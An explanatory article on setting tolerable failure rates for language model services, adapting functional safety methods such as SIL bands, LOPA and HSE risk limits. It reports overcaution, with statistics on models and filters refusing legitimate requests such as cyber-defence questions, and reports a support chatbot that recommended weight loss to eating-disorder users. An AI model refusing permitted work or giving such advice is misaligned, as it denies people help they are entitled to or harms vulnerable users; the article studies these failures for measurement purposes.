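# Setting acceptable failure rates for deployed language models

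## What counts as a failure and what a failure rate measures

An acceptable failure rate for a language model is the frequency of bad outcomes that an organisation is willing to tolerate in a service it runs. The service can fail by giving an answer that contributes to harm, or by withholding an answer that the user had every right to expect. No known method eliminates either kind of failure, and measures against one tend to increase the other. For example, a service that refuses every question about medicines will never recommend a wrong dose, but it also won't give the correct dose to someone who has lost the leaflet.

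Functional safety engineering, which deals with the reliability of protective equipment in places such as chemical plants, offers a way to set an acceptable failure rate. Engineers list the hazards (situations in which a system's behaviour could lead to harm), decide how often each harm is tolerable, and from that work out how reliable each safeguard must be. Anyone applying this method to a language model must first decide what counts as a failure and which occasions to include when calculating the rate.

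### The model and the service

A deployer is the organisation that offers a language model to users through a service. Often another company, the provider, built the model. The provider controls the training, and so determines most of what the model can do and which requests it declines by default. It may also run filters (separate classifiers or rules that check requests or answers and can block them) on its own servers. The deployer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It can also add its own filters, and it decides which subjects the service covers, who may use it and when staff take over from the model.

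The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" and "provider" a little differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their own authority outside personal life, and a provider as whoever puts a system or model on the market under their own name. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that builds someone else's model into a customer chatbot and sells it under its own brand is the provider of that AI system. In the functional sense used for setting targets, the same company is the deployer. The Act also separates the model from the system built on it, and the Austrian regulator RTR applies that distinction to the information chatbot on its own website.

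A failure rate is a property of the whole service, which includes the model, its instructions and any other safeguards. Anthropic ran the same tests on its model Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the system prompt of its consumer service, claude.ai. Adding these instructions raised the share of harmful requests that got no harmful help from 94.67% to 99.53%, cutting harmful responses more than tenfold without retraining the model. It also raised refusals of benign requests from 0% to 0.34%. The tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic runs in production, so even the results with the prompt don't measure the failure rate of the full service.

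Refusals also come from several places. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) distinguishes the provider's classifier on incoming requests, the model's own written refusal and a filter on finished answers. On one set of 1,319 benign prompts that look alarming, the provider's classifier stopped 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself declined a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused nearly three quarters of the refusals that a benchmark would attribute to the model's excessive caution. A deployer who rewrote the system prompt to reduce these refusals would be addressing only the smaller share, which came from the model.

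### Four outcomes, and some that fit none of them

A harmful output is an answer that can cause or contribute to harm in the setting where the service gives it, including through a dangerous error or omission. Over-refusal is failure to answer a legitimate request, whether the model declines it or a filter blocks it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts refusals the same way, on the grounds that the distinction does not matter to the user.

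| | The service answers | The service does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful output | Correct refusal |
| Legitimate request | Intended result | Over-refusal |

The rows are harder to fill in than the columns, because a request's wording does not settle whether it is legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer networks, where every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, and 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. The same request from an anonymous member of the public might deserve a refusal, so a deployer that checks who its users are can judge legitimacy differently from one that cannot.

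The table's larger problem is that it counts every answer to a legitimate request as a success. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an eating-disorder support chatbot that was suspended after users reported that it repeatedly recommended weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. The service was meant for these users, so a test that checked only for improper requests and refusals would have missed the problem. The table would also miss harmful omissions, such as when an assistant gives a user with crushing chest pain accurate information about indigestion but doesn't mention a possible heart attack.

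Some replies are half refusal and half answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to make the injection safer. The graders used a deliberately strict rule that counted such responses as failures, though many of them discouraged drug use. A drugs charity might well count the same reply as a good one. Other replies only look like refusals. Jordan found that a search for refusal phrases at the start of replies put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while judges who scored the content put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with something like an apology and then answered. An answer can also be so hedged that it is of little use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, treats excessive or judgmental caveats as a fault alongside outright refusal.

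A user may also get a worse answer from a different model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's account of a service in which, when classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5 on a topic such as cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for the service, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Either method is defensible, but a deployer has to choose one before it measures, or it will be tempted to choose after seeing the results.

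An over-refusal can be dangerous. If a filter blocks a message about an overdose because the message names a drug, the user gets no answer and may call an ambulance too late. It makes sense to count that event against both the over-refusal target and the harm target.

### Out of how many?

Suppose a health information service gives a million responses in a month, and in 100 of them the user has described a medical emergency but the response does not direct them to urgent care. Engineers use the word "demand" for an occasion on which a hazard arises and a safeguard or correct answer is needed, so each emergency that a user describes is a demand. The traffic figures below are invented, and each bad response occurs in a separate conversation with a different user.

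| Counted per | Number in the month | Rate for the same 100 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Conversation | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| User | 40,000 | 0.25% |
| Demand | 1,000 | 10% |

A press release could truthfully describe this service as 99.99% safe, even though the service mishandled one in ten of the 1,000 emergencies.

The rates measure different things. The rate per user is the chance that a given person met the failure during the month, and it depends on how the failures cluster. If the 100 bad answers had all gone to 20 people, 0.05% of users would have been affected, each of them five times. The rate per response is easy to compute, but harmless responses dilute it. If the deployer adds a recipe feature that generates another million harmless responses, the rate per response halves to 0.005%, while the same 100 people get the same bad answers. The rate per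 demand stays at 10%. Of the four rates, it is the closest to what engineers mean by the reliability of a safeguard. Multiplying it by the share of responses that meet a demand gives the rate per response. Here, one response in 1,000 meets a demand and one demand in ten goes wrong, so one response in 10,000 is bad. A deployer can use the same relation in reverse to help turn a tolerable amount of harm into a maximum rate.

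Its drawback is that somebody has to find the 1,000 emergencies among the million responses. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicide, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a great deal.

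Counting responses one at a time also misses harm that accumulates over a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that, in simulated conversations with vulnerable users, chatbots' scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversation went on, and harm rarely came from a single response. A mental-health service therefore also needs a failure rate per conversation and a rule for judging each conversation as a whole.

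Writing a failure rate as a question can make it less vague. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form with four slots: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which countable event is the harm, and over what period. For the invented service, the question would be: "Each month, in how many of the conversations where a user describes a medical emergency does the assistant fail to direct the user to urgent care?"

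### Base rates

The base rate of a category is its share of real traffic. Most harmful requests and emergencies are rare, so a safeguard that looks accurate on a balanced test can be wrong about most of what it flags in use.

Take a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. On a test set split evenly between the two, 99% of its flags are correct. Now put it in a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the filter flags 90 of them; 99,900 are legitimate and it flags 999. Only about 8% of the flags are correct, and the filter blocks eleven legitimate users for every harmful request it stops. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the general formula. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of harmful cases the filter catches and *f* for the share of legitimate cases it wrongly flags:

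share of flags that are correct = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Tests of a commercial filter gave similar results. *SITO* (2026) calculated that if 1% of messages were harmful, between 18% and 36% of the filter's flags would be correct in three categories, including bullying and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). The harmless test messages closely resembled harmful ones, so the share of correct flags would probably be higher on an ordinary platform, though it could be lower on one where people mostly talk about money, dating or games. Finding the true figure for a platform requires testing the filter on that platform's own traffic.

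Base rates differ between services and also within a single service. In the real conversations that *ShareChat* (2025) collected from five platforms, toxic language appeared in about 3% to 4% of conversations on the search assistant Perplexity and 11% to 13% on the chatbot Grok. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns people about risky chatbot replies. Conversations about physical health made up less than 6% of the sample, but the tool flagged 68.8% of their turns. A flag doesn't prove harm, but an average over the whole sample would have hidden the subject that most needed review.

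### Test prompts and real traffic

Developers usually test on prompts chosen for difficulty, because they learn little from a test that every model passes. OpenAI built the main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra around cases that its existing models handled badly and ran them without the full service's safeguards. It states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the method of provoking failures, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate for the same model.

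Over-refusal rates can differ widely between test sets and real traffic. The filters in *PGuard* (2026) wrongly blocked between about 6% and 15% of requests in two test sets of harmless prompts that look suspicious. They blocked 4% to 5% of requests in real benign text traffic and less than 1% in traffic that mixed text with other media.

When failure rates from ordinary use are unavailable, rates from deliberately difficult tests are easily mistaken for them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among users in the United States. They estimated that conversations in which users sought support on the subject rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The failure rate thus fell from 60% to about a third while the number of failures grew, which is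 a good reason to track both. But the rates behind these failure totals come from OpenAI's results on deliberately challenging conversations, which OpenAI says do not describe ordinary use. The failure totals are therefore probably too high, possibly by a large factor. The downward trend in the rate is more reliable, provided the bias was similar in both years.

A test can also understate how often a model fails. On child safety, Anthropic's bare model gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single harmful prompts, but behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of longer conversations where a simulated user steered towards harm. The two scores measure different things, since the conversations were harder and every turn was graded. Even so, a deployer whose users hold long conversations would be unwise to rely on the single-prompt score.

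### One model, two settings

Suppose a shop's support assistant and a health information line use the same model, which mishandles one in ten medical emergencies. If an emergency comes up in one in 100,000 of the shop's conversations and one in 100 of the health line's, the shop mishandles an emergency once in a million conversations and the health line once in a thousand. The shop may reasonably leave the model as it is and add a line to the system prompt about calling an ambulance, but that would not be enough for the health line.

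Whether a refusal counts as a failure also depends on the deployment. An assistant that sells garden furniture is no less useful for declining to discuss the dose of a blood thinner, and its deployer can put the whole subject out of scope. On the health line, the same refusal is a failure, and some callers will look for the answer from a worse source.

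## How functional safety engineering derives reliability targets from hazards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. In an introductory guide, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power when the windings get too hot provides functional safety. Better insulation protects against the same hazard but isn't functional safety, because it doesn't have to detect anything or act.

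A safety function is an action, such as cutting the power, that brings a system to a safe state when a hazard arises. Engineers specify what the function must do and how reliably it must do it. In IEC's example, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis shows that lifting the cover by 5 mm must turn off the motor and apply the brake, and that the blade must stop within one second. The required reliability depends on how severe the injury could be, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and on how often workers lift the cover. Two factories could therefore need different reliability from the same interlock, just as the shop and the health line need different reliability from the same model.

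The general standard is IEC 61508, in full IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The edition in force dates from 2010, and voting on its successor closed on 13 November 2026. IEC 61511 adapts the method to the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants. The draft of the new edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2025) offers a framework and example techniques but doesn't specify how reliable any particular safety function must be. Some industries have set their own minimums. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods* presents the minimum safety integrity levels (SILs) in a Norwegian oil and gas guideline as an alternative to deriving a target for each case.

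### From a hazard to a required reliability

The work usually starts with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant section by section and looks for ways each quantity could depart from its intended value, such as too much pressure or no flow. For each deviation, it records the possible causes, the consequences and the safeguards already in place.

*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft of IEC 61511. The deviation is high pressure in a polymer reactor, caused by either a loss of cooling water or a failure of the steam control loop. Either could rupture a plastic column and release flammable vapour, and the fire could kill someone. The plant had lost its cooling water once in 15 years, so the team cautiously assumed a rate of once in 10 years.

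Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, set out the steps that follow:

1. Estimate how often the harm would occur with only the process and its ordinary controls.
2. Decide what frequency is tolerable for harm of that severity, a choice that belongs to company policy and, in many countries, to law.
3. Compare the two to find how much the risk must fall.
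4. Work out how much of that reduction other protective measures already provide.
5. Assign the remainder to the safety function.

For a safety function that acts only occasionally, the final step is a division. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed:

required PFD = tolerable frequency of the harm / frequency of the harm without the safety function

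The reliability target is only as accurate as the two frequencies used to calculate it. Foord and colleagues warn that it is difficult to estimate how often the causes occur without excellent records of past incidents, which few plants have.

### The four safety integrity levels

Engineers sort the required reliability into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level allows a tenth as many failures as the level below it.

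| Level | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

The two columns exist because equipment failures lead to harm in two ways. Foord and colleagues compare a car's airbag with its steering. A failed airbag causes no injury until there is a crash, so the injury rate depends on how often crashes happen and on the chance that the airbag fails in one. Drivers use the steering all the time, so its failure rate is, in effect, the accident rate. The standards put the boundary between the two columns at about one demand a year.

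For equipment in the low-demand column, reliability also depends on testing. A stuck valve gives no sign of trouble until somebody tests it or needs it. If dangerous faults arise at a rate λ and engineers test the valve at intervals of T, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average:

PFD ≈ λT / 2

A valve that fails dangerously once in 50 years on average has a failure rate, λ, of 0.02 per year. If it is tested every six months, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.02 × 0.5 / 2, or 0.005. If it is tested every five years, the PFD rises to 0.05, and the valve drops from safety integrity level (SIL) 2 to SIL 1.

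The same equipment can have two safety integrity levels (SILs) at once. Foord and colleagues describe a function that fails once in 50 years and guards against two hazards, one arising 25 times a year and the other once in 10 years. It reaches SIL 1 for the frequent hazard but SIL 3 for the rare one, because demands from the frequent hazard reveal faults almost as soon as they occur.

With 1,000 emergencies a month, the health service from the previous section would be far into the high-demand column, which uses hourly rates. Hourly rates suit equipment that breaks and stays broken, so that the next demand causes an accident. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a language model, which can mishandle one emergency and answer the next correctly, so the failure rate per demand remains the useful figure however busy the service is. A deployer can therefore borrow the PFD arithmetic, but the result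 wouldn't entitle it to claim a SIL.

The IEC's draft also sets a floor for the bands. A single safety-related system can't have a target below a PFD of 0.00001 or below one dangerous failure in a billion hours, because the IEC regards those figures as the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Most functions need far less reliability than that. Foord and colleagues report that on a fairly typical offshore gas platform, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. They treat a result of SIL 3 or 4 as a reason to ask whether the plant relies too heavily on one safeguard and needs a redesign. All these figures cover only dangerous failures, so engineers have to limit false shutdowns separately.

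### Risk graphs

When a plant has hundreds of safety functions, a long study of each is impractical, so the team can use a risk graph, which is a quick decision tree. The team chooses a category for the severity of the consequence, for how often people are exposed, for their chance of escaping, and for how often the event would occur without the safety function. Each branch ends in a SIL or in "no requirement".

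Each company has to calibrate the graph's categories by assigning them numbers that fit its own tolerable frequency. Suppose an event would occur once in 20 years without the safety function, and someone is in the danger zone a tenth of the time with no chance of escape. The expected rate is then 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005 deaths a year. A company that tolerates one such death in 10,000 years needs a PFD of 0.02 (SIL 1), while a company that tolerates only one in 100,000 years needs 0.002 (SIL 2). If the stricter company copies the other's graph, it will set the SIL one level too low for every function on that branch.

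Even a calibrated risk graph is coarse, because its four inputs and its output each span a factor of ten. Foord and colleagues estimate that the result could spread over five orders of magnitude in the worst case, where every error points the same way. They consider the method adequate where many functions each guard against a small part of the total risk, since overestimates and underestimates will then tend to cancel out. They recommend using risk graphs first, at about 25 functions a day, and then reassessing any function at SIL 2 or above with a more careful method, at about five a day.

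### Layer of protection analysis

That more careful method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed it with several companies in the 1990s (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*). The team takes one harmful event, lists what could start it and how often each cause occurs, and multiplies each frequency by the chance that each layer of protection fails.

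In a simplified example, a tank could overflow and cause a fatal fire. The controller that regulates its level fails once in five years, or 0.2 times a year. An alarm should then prompt an operator to close a valve, and a separate control loop should slow the pump. Each of these two layers fails one time in ten. The company tolerates one such fire in 100,000 years. In this example, every overflow ignites and someone is always nearby.

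| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The level controller fails | | 0.2 a year |
| The alarm and operator also fail | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 a year |
| The separate control loop also fails | 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.002 a year |
| Tolerable frequency | | 0.00001 a year |
| Required PFD of a new safety function | 0.00001 / 0.002 | 0.005 |

Without a new safety function, the fire would occur about once in 500 years, which is 200 times too often. An automatic shut-off with a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, would reduce this to the tolerable frequency. The PFD matters more than the SIL band, because a shut-off with a PFD of 0.009 is also SIL 2 but would leave a fire frequency of 0.000018 a year, nearly twice the tolerable figure. The 0.005 target applies to the sensor, logic and valve combined, so the valve with six-monthly tests in the earlier example would use up the entire allowance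 and leave nothing for the sensor or logic.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, since one cause that disables two of them makes the true frequency much higher than the product. LOPA therefore restricts what counts as an independent layer. In the draft annex that Frederickson reproduces, a protective measure qualifies only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold, targets the specific hazardous event, doesn't depend on the other layers, is reliable, and can be tested regularly. The annex gives typical PFDs of 0.1 for a control loop or an operator's response to an alarm, and 0.01 for a relief valve or a trained person who is not under stress. For a person under stress, the figure is between 0.5 and 1, so a team can claim almost no protection from that person's actions.

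Teams may also count circumstances that make harm less likely, such as the chance that nobody is nearby. In the reactor example, the loss of cooling water occurs 0.1 times a year. Controls on ignition sources, the temperature control loop, the alarm and restricted access each reduce the risk tenfold, and the relief valve reduces it a hundredfold. The resulting frequency of one event in ten million years met the company's criterion. The team still added another safety function because the plant already had the pressure sensor and the extra protection cost little.

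### Cars and aircraft

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses a method that resembles a risk graph. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (how bad the injury would be), exposure (how common the driving situation is) and controllability (how able the driver or others are to avoid the harm). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or no ASIL if ordinary quality management is enough. ASIL D applies only when all three ratings are at their worst, meaning a life-threatening injury, a common situation and little chance of avoiding the harm.

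*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects the resulting targets for random hardware failures. The target is one failure per ten million hours for ASIL B and C, which cover systems such as headlights and cruise control, and one per 100 million hours for ASIL D, which covers a loss of braking on all wheels. Controllability has a close counterpart in language model services, since a user who can recognise a wrong answer is in less danger than one who can't.

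Aviation sets the target directly from the effect of the failure. Under the American guidance in Zamalloa-Chion's table, a failure that significantly increases the crew's workload may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. One that seriously or fatally injures a small number of passengers may occur at most once in ten million hours, and one that would normally destroy the aircraft at most once in a billion. Unlike a chemical company using IEC 61511, an aircraft manufacturer doesn't choose its own tolerable frequency.

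### Random and systematic failures

The calculations above work well for random hardware failures, such as a valve corroding or a relay burning out. Nobody can predict when a particular valve or relay will fail, but large numbers of them fail at a fairly steady rate that engineers can measure. The ILO Encyclopaedia contrasts these failures with systematic faults, such as errors in specification or design that make a system fail under a particular combination of inputs or environmental conditions.

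Software doesn't wear out, so its own faults are all systematic. If a program misreads a negative temperature, every copy will misread it every time, and running a thousand copies won't reveal a failure rate. IEC's draft accepts that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures. It still lets developers claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if they have followed all the standard's requirements.

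For software, then, a SIL mainly prescribes how to develop it, with greater rigour at higher levels. The third edition of the software part (IEC, 2026) covers traceability from each requirement to the code and tests, regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and verify a program. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" its development achieved. IEC bases its measures against systematic faults on practical experience and judgement. It is reasonable to expect fewer faults from more careful development, but a claim that software developed this way fails less than once in 1,000 demands rests far more on convention than the same claim about a valve.

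A language model's errors are mostly systematic in this sense. If it mistakes a certain description of a heart attack for indigestion, it will probably make the same mistake when another user describes the symptoms that way, although random sampling of words adds some variation. A deployer can still measure how often the model fails on a sample of real requests, but the figure holds only for that mix of requests.

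The IEC draft also addresses AI directly by dividing software into three technology classes. The standard applies unchanged to class I. For class II, developers must also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose third part, *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. Class III is for technology that can't meet the standard even with additional methods, and a general-purpose language model most likely belongs there. For this class, the draft extends the concept of a SIL only to the hardware that runs the software. A deployer can therefore use the derivation to set a target, but can't yet rely on the standard's prescribed methods to show that the model meets it.

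### Errors in practice

Decades of use have also produced a record of mistakes. Pearce, Catmur and Stevens describe refinery and petrochemical projects in which engineers did not always understand the importance of risk criteria, and warn against using the standard's illustrative risk graph without calibrating it. *What Factors Should I Take Into Account When Planning To Use A Risk Graph Method*, from the automation company Omron, similarly warns that the example figures won't necessarily make a particular application safe.

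Fearnley, in *Where are your SIL assessments now?*, draws on years of consulting to describe equipment suppliers who produced generic assessments from uncalibrated graphs, without considering where the machine would stand or how many people would work near it. Typically, the supplier concluded that the machine needed a single SIL 1 temperature trip, regardless of the risk at the buyer's plant. Buyers also assume that a "SIL rated" valve gives them a SIL rated function, although the target applies to everything from the sensor to the valve.

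One of the most common mistakes in LOPA is to consider each cause separately. Chambers, who works for Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), demonstrates this with a petrol tank that could overflow and explode, as one did at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005. The overflow has five possible causes, including a faulty gauge and an operator selecting the wrong tank. Considered separately, four of them require a SIL 1 safety function and the fifth requires none. The most demanding cause requires a PFD of about 0.017. But any of the five can make the tank overflow, so their frequencies must be added, which gives a required PFD of 0.0046, or SIL 2. A company that designed for only the most demanding cause would exceed its tolerable frequency by a factor of 3.7.

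*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) finds that companies often mistakenly set the tolerable frequency of a single event using a published limit on one worker's risk of death from all hazards together. If a site has 100 hazardous events and each meets a target of one in 100,000 years, one of them could occur every 1,000 years on average, and the risk to the most exposed worker may be intolerable. To convert the published limit into a target for each event, a company needs to know how many hazards there are and who is exposed to them.

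Other teams count the same protection more than once. Fearnley has seen assessments that counted an alarm, the operator's response to it and an automatic action as three layers, although all three depended on one instrument. If the two existing layers in the worked example shared a sensor, only one would count. The required PFD would then fall from 0.005 to 0.0005, and the new shut-off would need SIL 3.

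Some layers counted in the analysis do not exist in practice. One team wanted credit for operators pressing a compressor's emergency stop when an alarm sounded, so Fearnley had the team telephone the control room. The operators said they would send someone to look at the machine and wait for the automatic trips, because restarting the plant after a shutdown took 24 hours of work. The team may also have claimed that nobody would be near the machine, which sending someone to look would contradict. At other sites, the "restricted area" that justified such a claim was a line painted on the ground, and staff used the space for storage.

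LOPA can also exaggerate a risk. Beedle took a pressure vessel with a SIL 2 trip and recalculated the frequency of a fatal accident under five sets of assumptions. The strictest gave one death in 100,000 years and the most lenient gave one in 400 million years, a 4,000-fold difference for the same equipment. Beedle judges that such assumptions account for more than 90% of a LOPA's accuracy and the failure data for less than 10%. HSE's experience suggests that the data matter too. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) compared companies' studies after Buncefield, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *The "original" LOPA* lists the representativeness of the data first among the concerns raised by the comparison.

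For the pressure vessel, Beedle recommends looking beyond the required SIL. Refitting the feed pump so that it could not produce a dangerous pressure would remove the hazard and the need for a SIL 2 trip. Beedle also thinks LOPA is sometimes the wrong tool, particularly for work such as crane lifts, where people are both the main cause of accidents and the main protection against them. An estimate of human error much below one in 100 is hard to defend, so the calculation leaves a gap that no added procedure can close, and a close study of the task may be more useful.

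An assessment that was right when written can become wrong later. Fearnley found safety trips that activated almost weekly, although the standard classes anything that acts more than about once a year as a high-demand function, which has a different kind of target. Few companies routinely reviewed their assessments or checked them before modifying a plant. Fearnley also found actions marked "closed" because the person responsible had asked someone else to do them. An alarm might therefore never have been tested, although the calculation still used a 90% chance that it would work.

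## Choosing how much harm is tolerable

Every calculation in the previous section starts from a tolerable frequency of harm, which someone has to choose because nothing in the system determines it. A deployer can base the choice on a fixed limit on risk, the performance of the person or service that the model replaces, the results of other models, or the law.

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), by the British regulator HSE, defines a tolerable risk as one that people live with to secure a benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly. They keep it under review and reduce it further when they can. An acceptable risk, by contrast, is one they will take more or less as it is.

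### Absolute limits

HSE's own limits concern one person's chance of dying in a given year because of a hazardous activity. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these figures:

| Annual risk of death | Status |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers, with rare exceptions |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public |
| From 1 in a million up to those limits | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
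| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE based the figures on risks people already faced. A risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only a few small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, exceeded it. HSE judged that the public should face at most a tenth of that, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home.

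Between the limits, an organisation must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it further unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, sums up the principle in two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" To answer the second in money, the operator compares the cost of a measure with the value of its benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. The operator first multiplies the value of the benefit by a factor of at least one, which rises as the risk approaches the upper limit. HSE mentioned a maximum of ten but found it hard to say how the factor should rise.

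Suppose a health information line has 500,000 users a year, and its wrong answers contribute to one death a year. The average risk is 2 in a million, just inside the ALARP region. A team of nurses reviewing risky conversations would halve that risk, preventing half a death a year on average. At HSE's 2008 value, that benefit is worth £825,000. If the team costs £1.2 million a year, the cost is about 1.5 times the benefit. The deployer would have to hire the nurses if it used a factor of two, but not if it used a factor of one.

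The upper limit alone would be a poor target. For the same 500,000 users, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 50 deaths a year. HSE writes that the limits "rarely bite", because they were set for the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain. HSE relies much more on established good practice, which it expects companies to follow regardless of their risk estimates. It also recognises that new hazards may have no established good practice, and language model services largely lack it.

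The figures also cover only deaths, whereas most harmful outputs cause lesser harm, such as a delayed diagnosis, a lost deposit or a worsened eating disorder. HSE often puts a monetary value on injuries by comparing how society rates them with how it rates death. A deployer can similarly rank the harms its service could cause and set a tolerable frequency for each level of severity, but it will have to defend the ratios between those frequencies itself.

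### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies in a year. Societal risk describes how often events occur that kill a given number of people. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure came from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after safety improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks. The safety consultants Burnup and Smith find that HSE's framework, which industry uses widely, sets clear boundaries for individual risk but offers only guidance for societal risk.

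The distinction matters for a service that can grow quickly. If the health line expands to 50 million users with the same error rate, individual risk stays at 2 in a million while deaths rise from one a year to 100. The 50-death criterion still doesn't apply, because the victims die in separate incidents. HSE accepts, however, that the total can be unacceptable even when each person's risk is low. Under ALARP, the deployer could also have to spend a hundred times as much on a measure that halves the risk, because it would now prevent 50 deaths a year.

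One faulty model could also harm users of many services at once. HSE argued that society must consider the risk from the whole family of nuclear reactors, since any of them could cause a major accident. Similarly, hundreds of deployers may use one model, and an update that makes it mishandle messages about overdoses would affect all of them in the same week. The combined harm could be intolerable even if each deployer stayed within its own limit. Only the provider or a regulator can set a limit on that total.

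An average can hide a much higher risk to some people. HSE notes that the average risk from gas was very low, but tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk. A health line should therefore estimate the risk to users with serious illnesses separately from the risk to users who ask about a cold.

A deployer must also decide whether harm concentrated on a few people is worse than the same amount spread widely. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West describe what Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, called an individual value system. Under this system, disabling one person for a year has a greater social cost than disabling 365 people for a day each. By that reasoning, 100 bad answers to the same 20 vulnerable users may be worse than 100 bad answers to 100 people.

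Public concern about a risk doesn't always match the number of deaths it causes. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licensing for adventure activity providers, although such activities had caused few deaths. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care that society expects from organisations that take charge of young people. Anyone who deploys a language model to tutor children should expect similar demands.

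### The person or service replaced

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Society already accepts the human standard. Most human activities have no agreed measure of performance, but a doctor can still judge whether a competent colleague would have given the same answer. Where objective measures exist, as in reading medical scans, regulators could set a numerical minimum and raise it as the technology improves.

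People may accept fewer errors from a machine than from a person, though. At a Copenhagen hospital, a new AI system for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient, and the team realised that it had never decided how many errors to accept. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked radiology staff how many errors they would accept. On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. In earlier research, the AI had made errors in 13% of cases and human readers in 10% to 14%, so neither had met the standard the staff set for AI. The survey covered a single department, and the question about humans always came first, which may have influenced the answers about AI.

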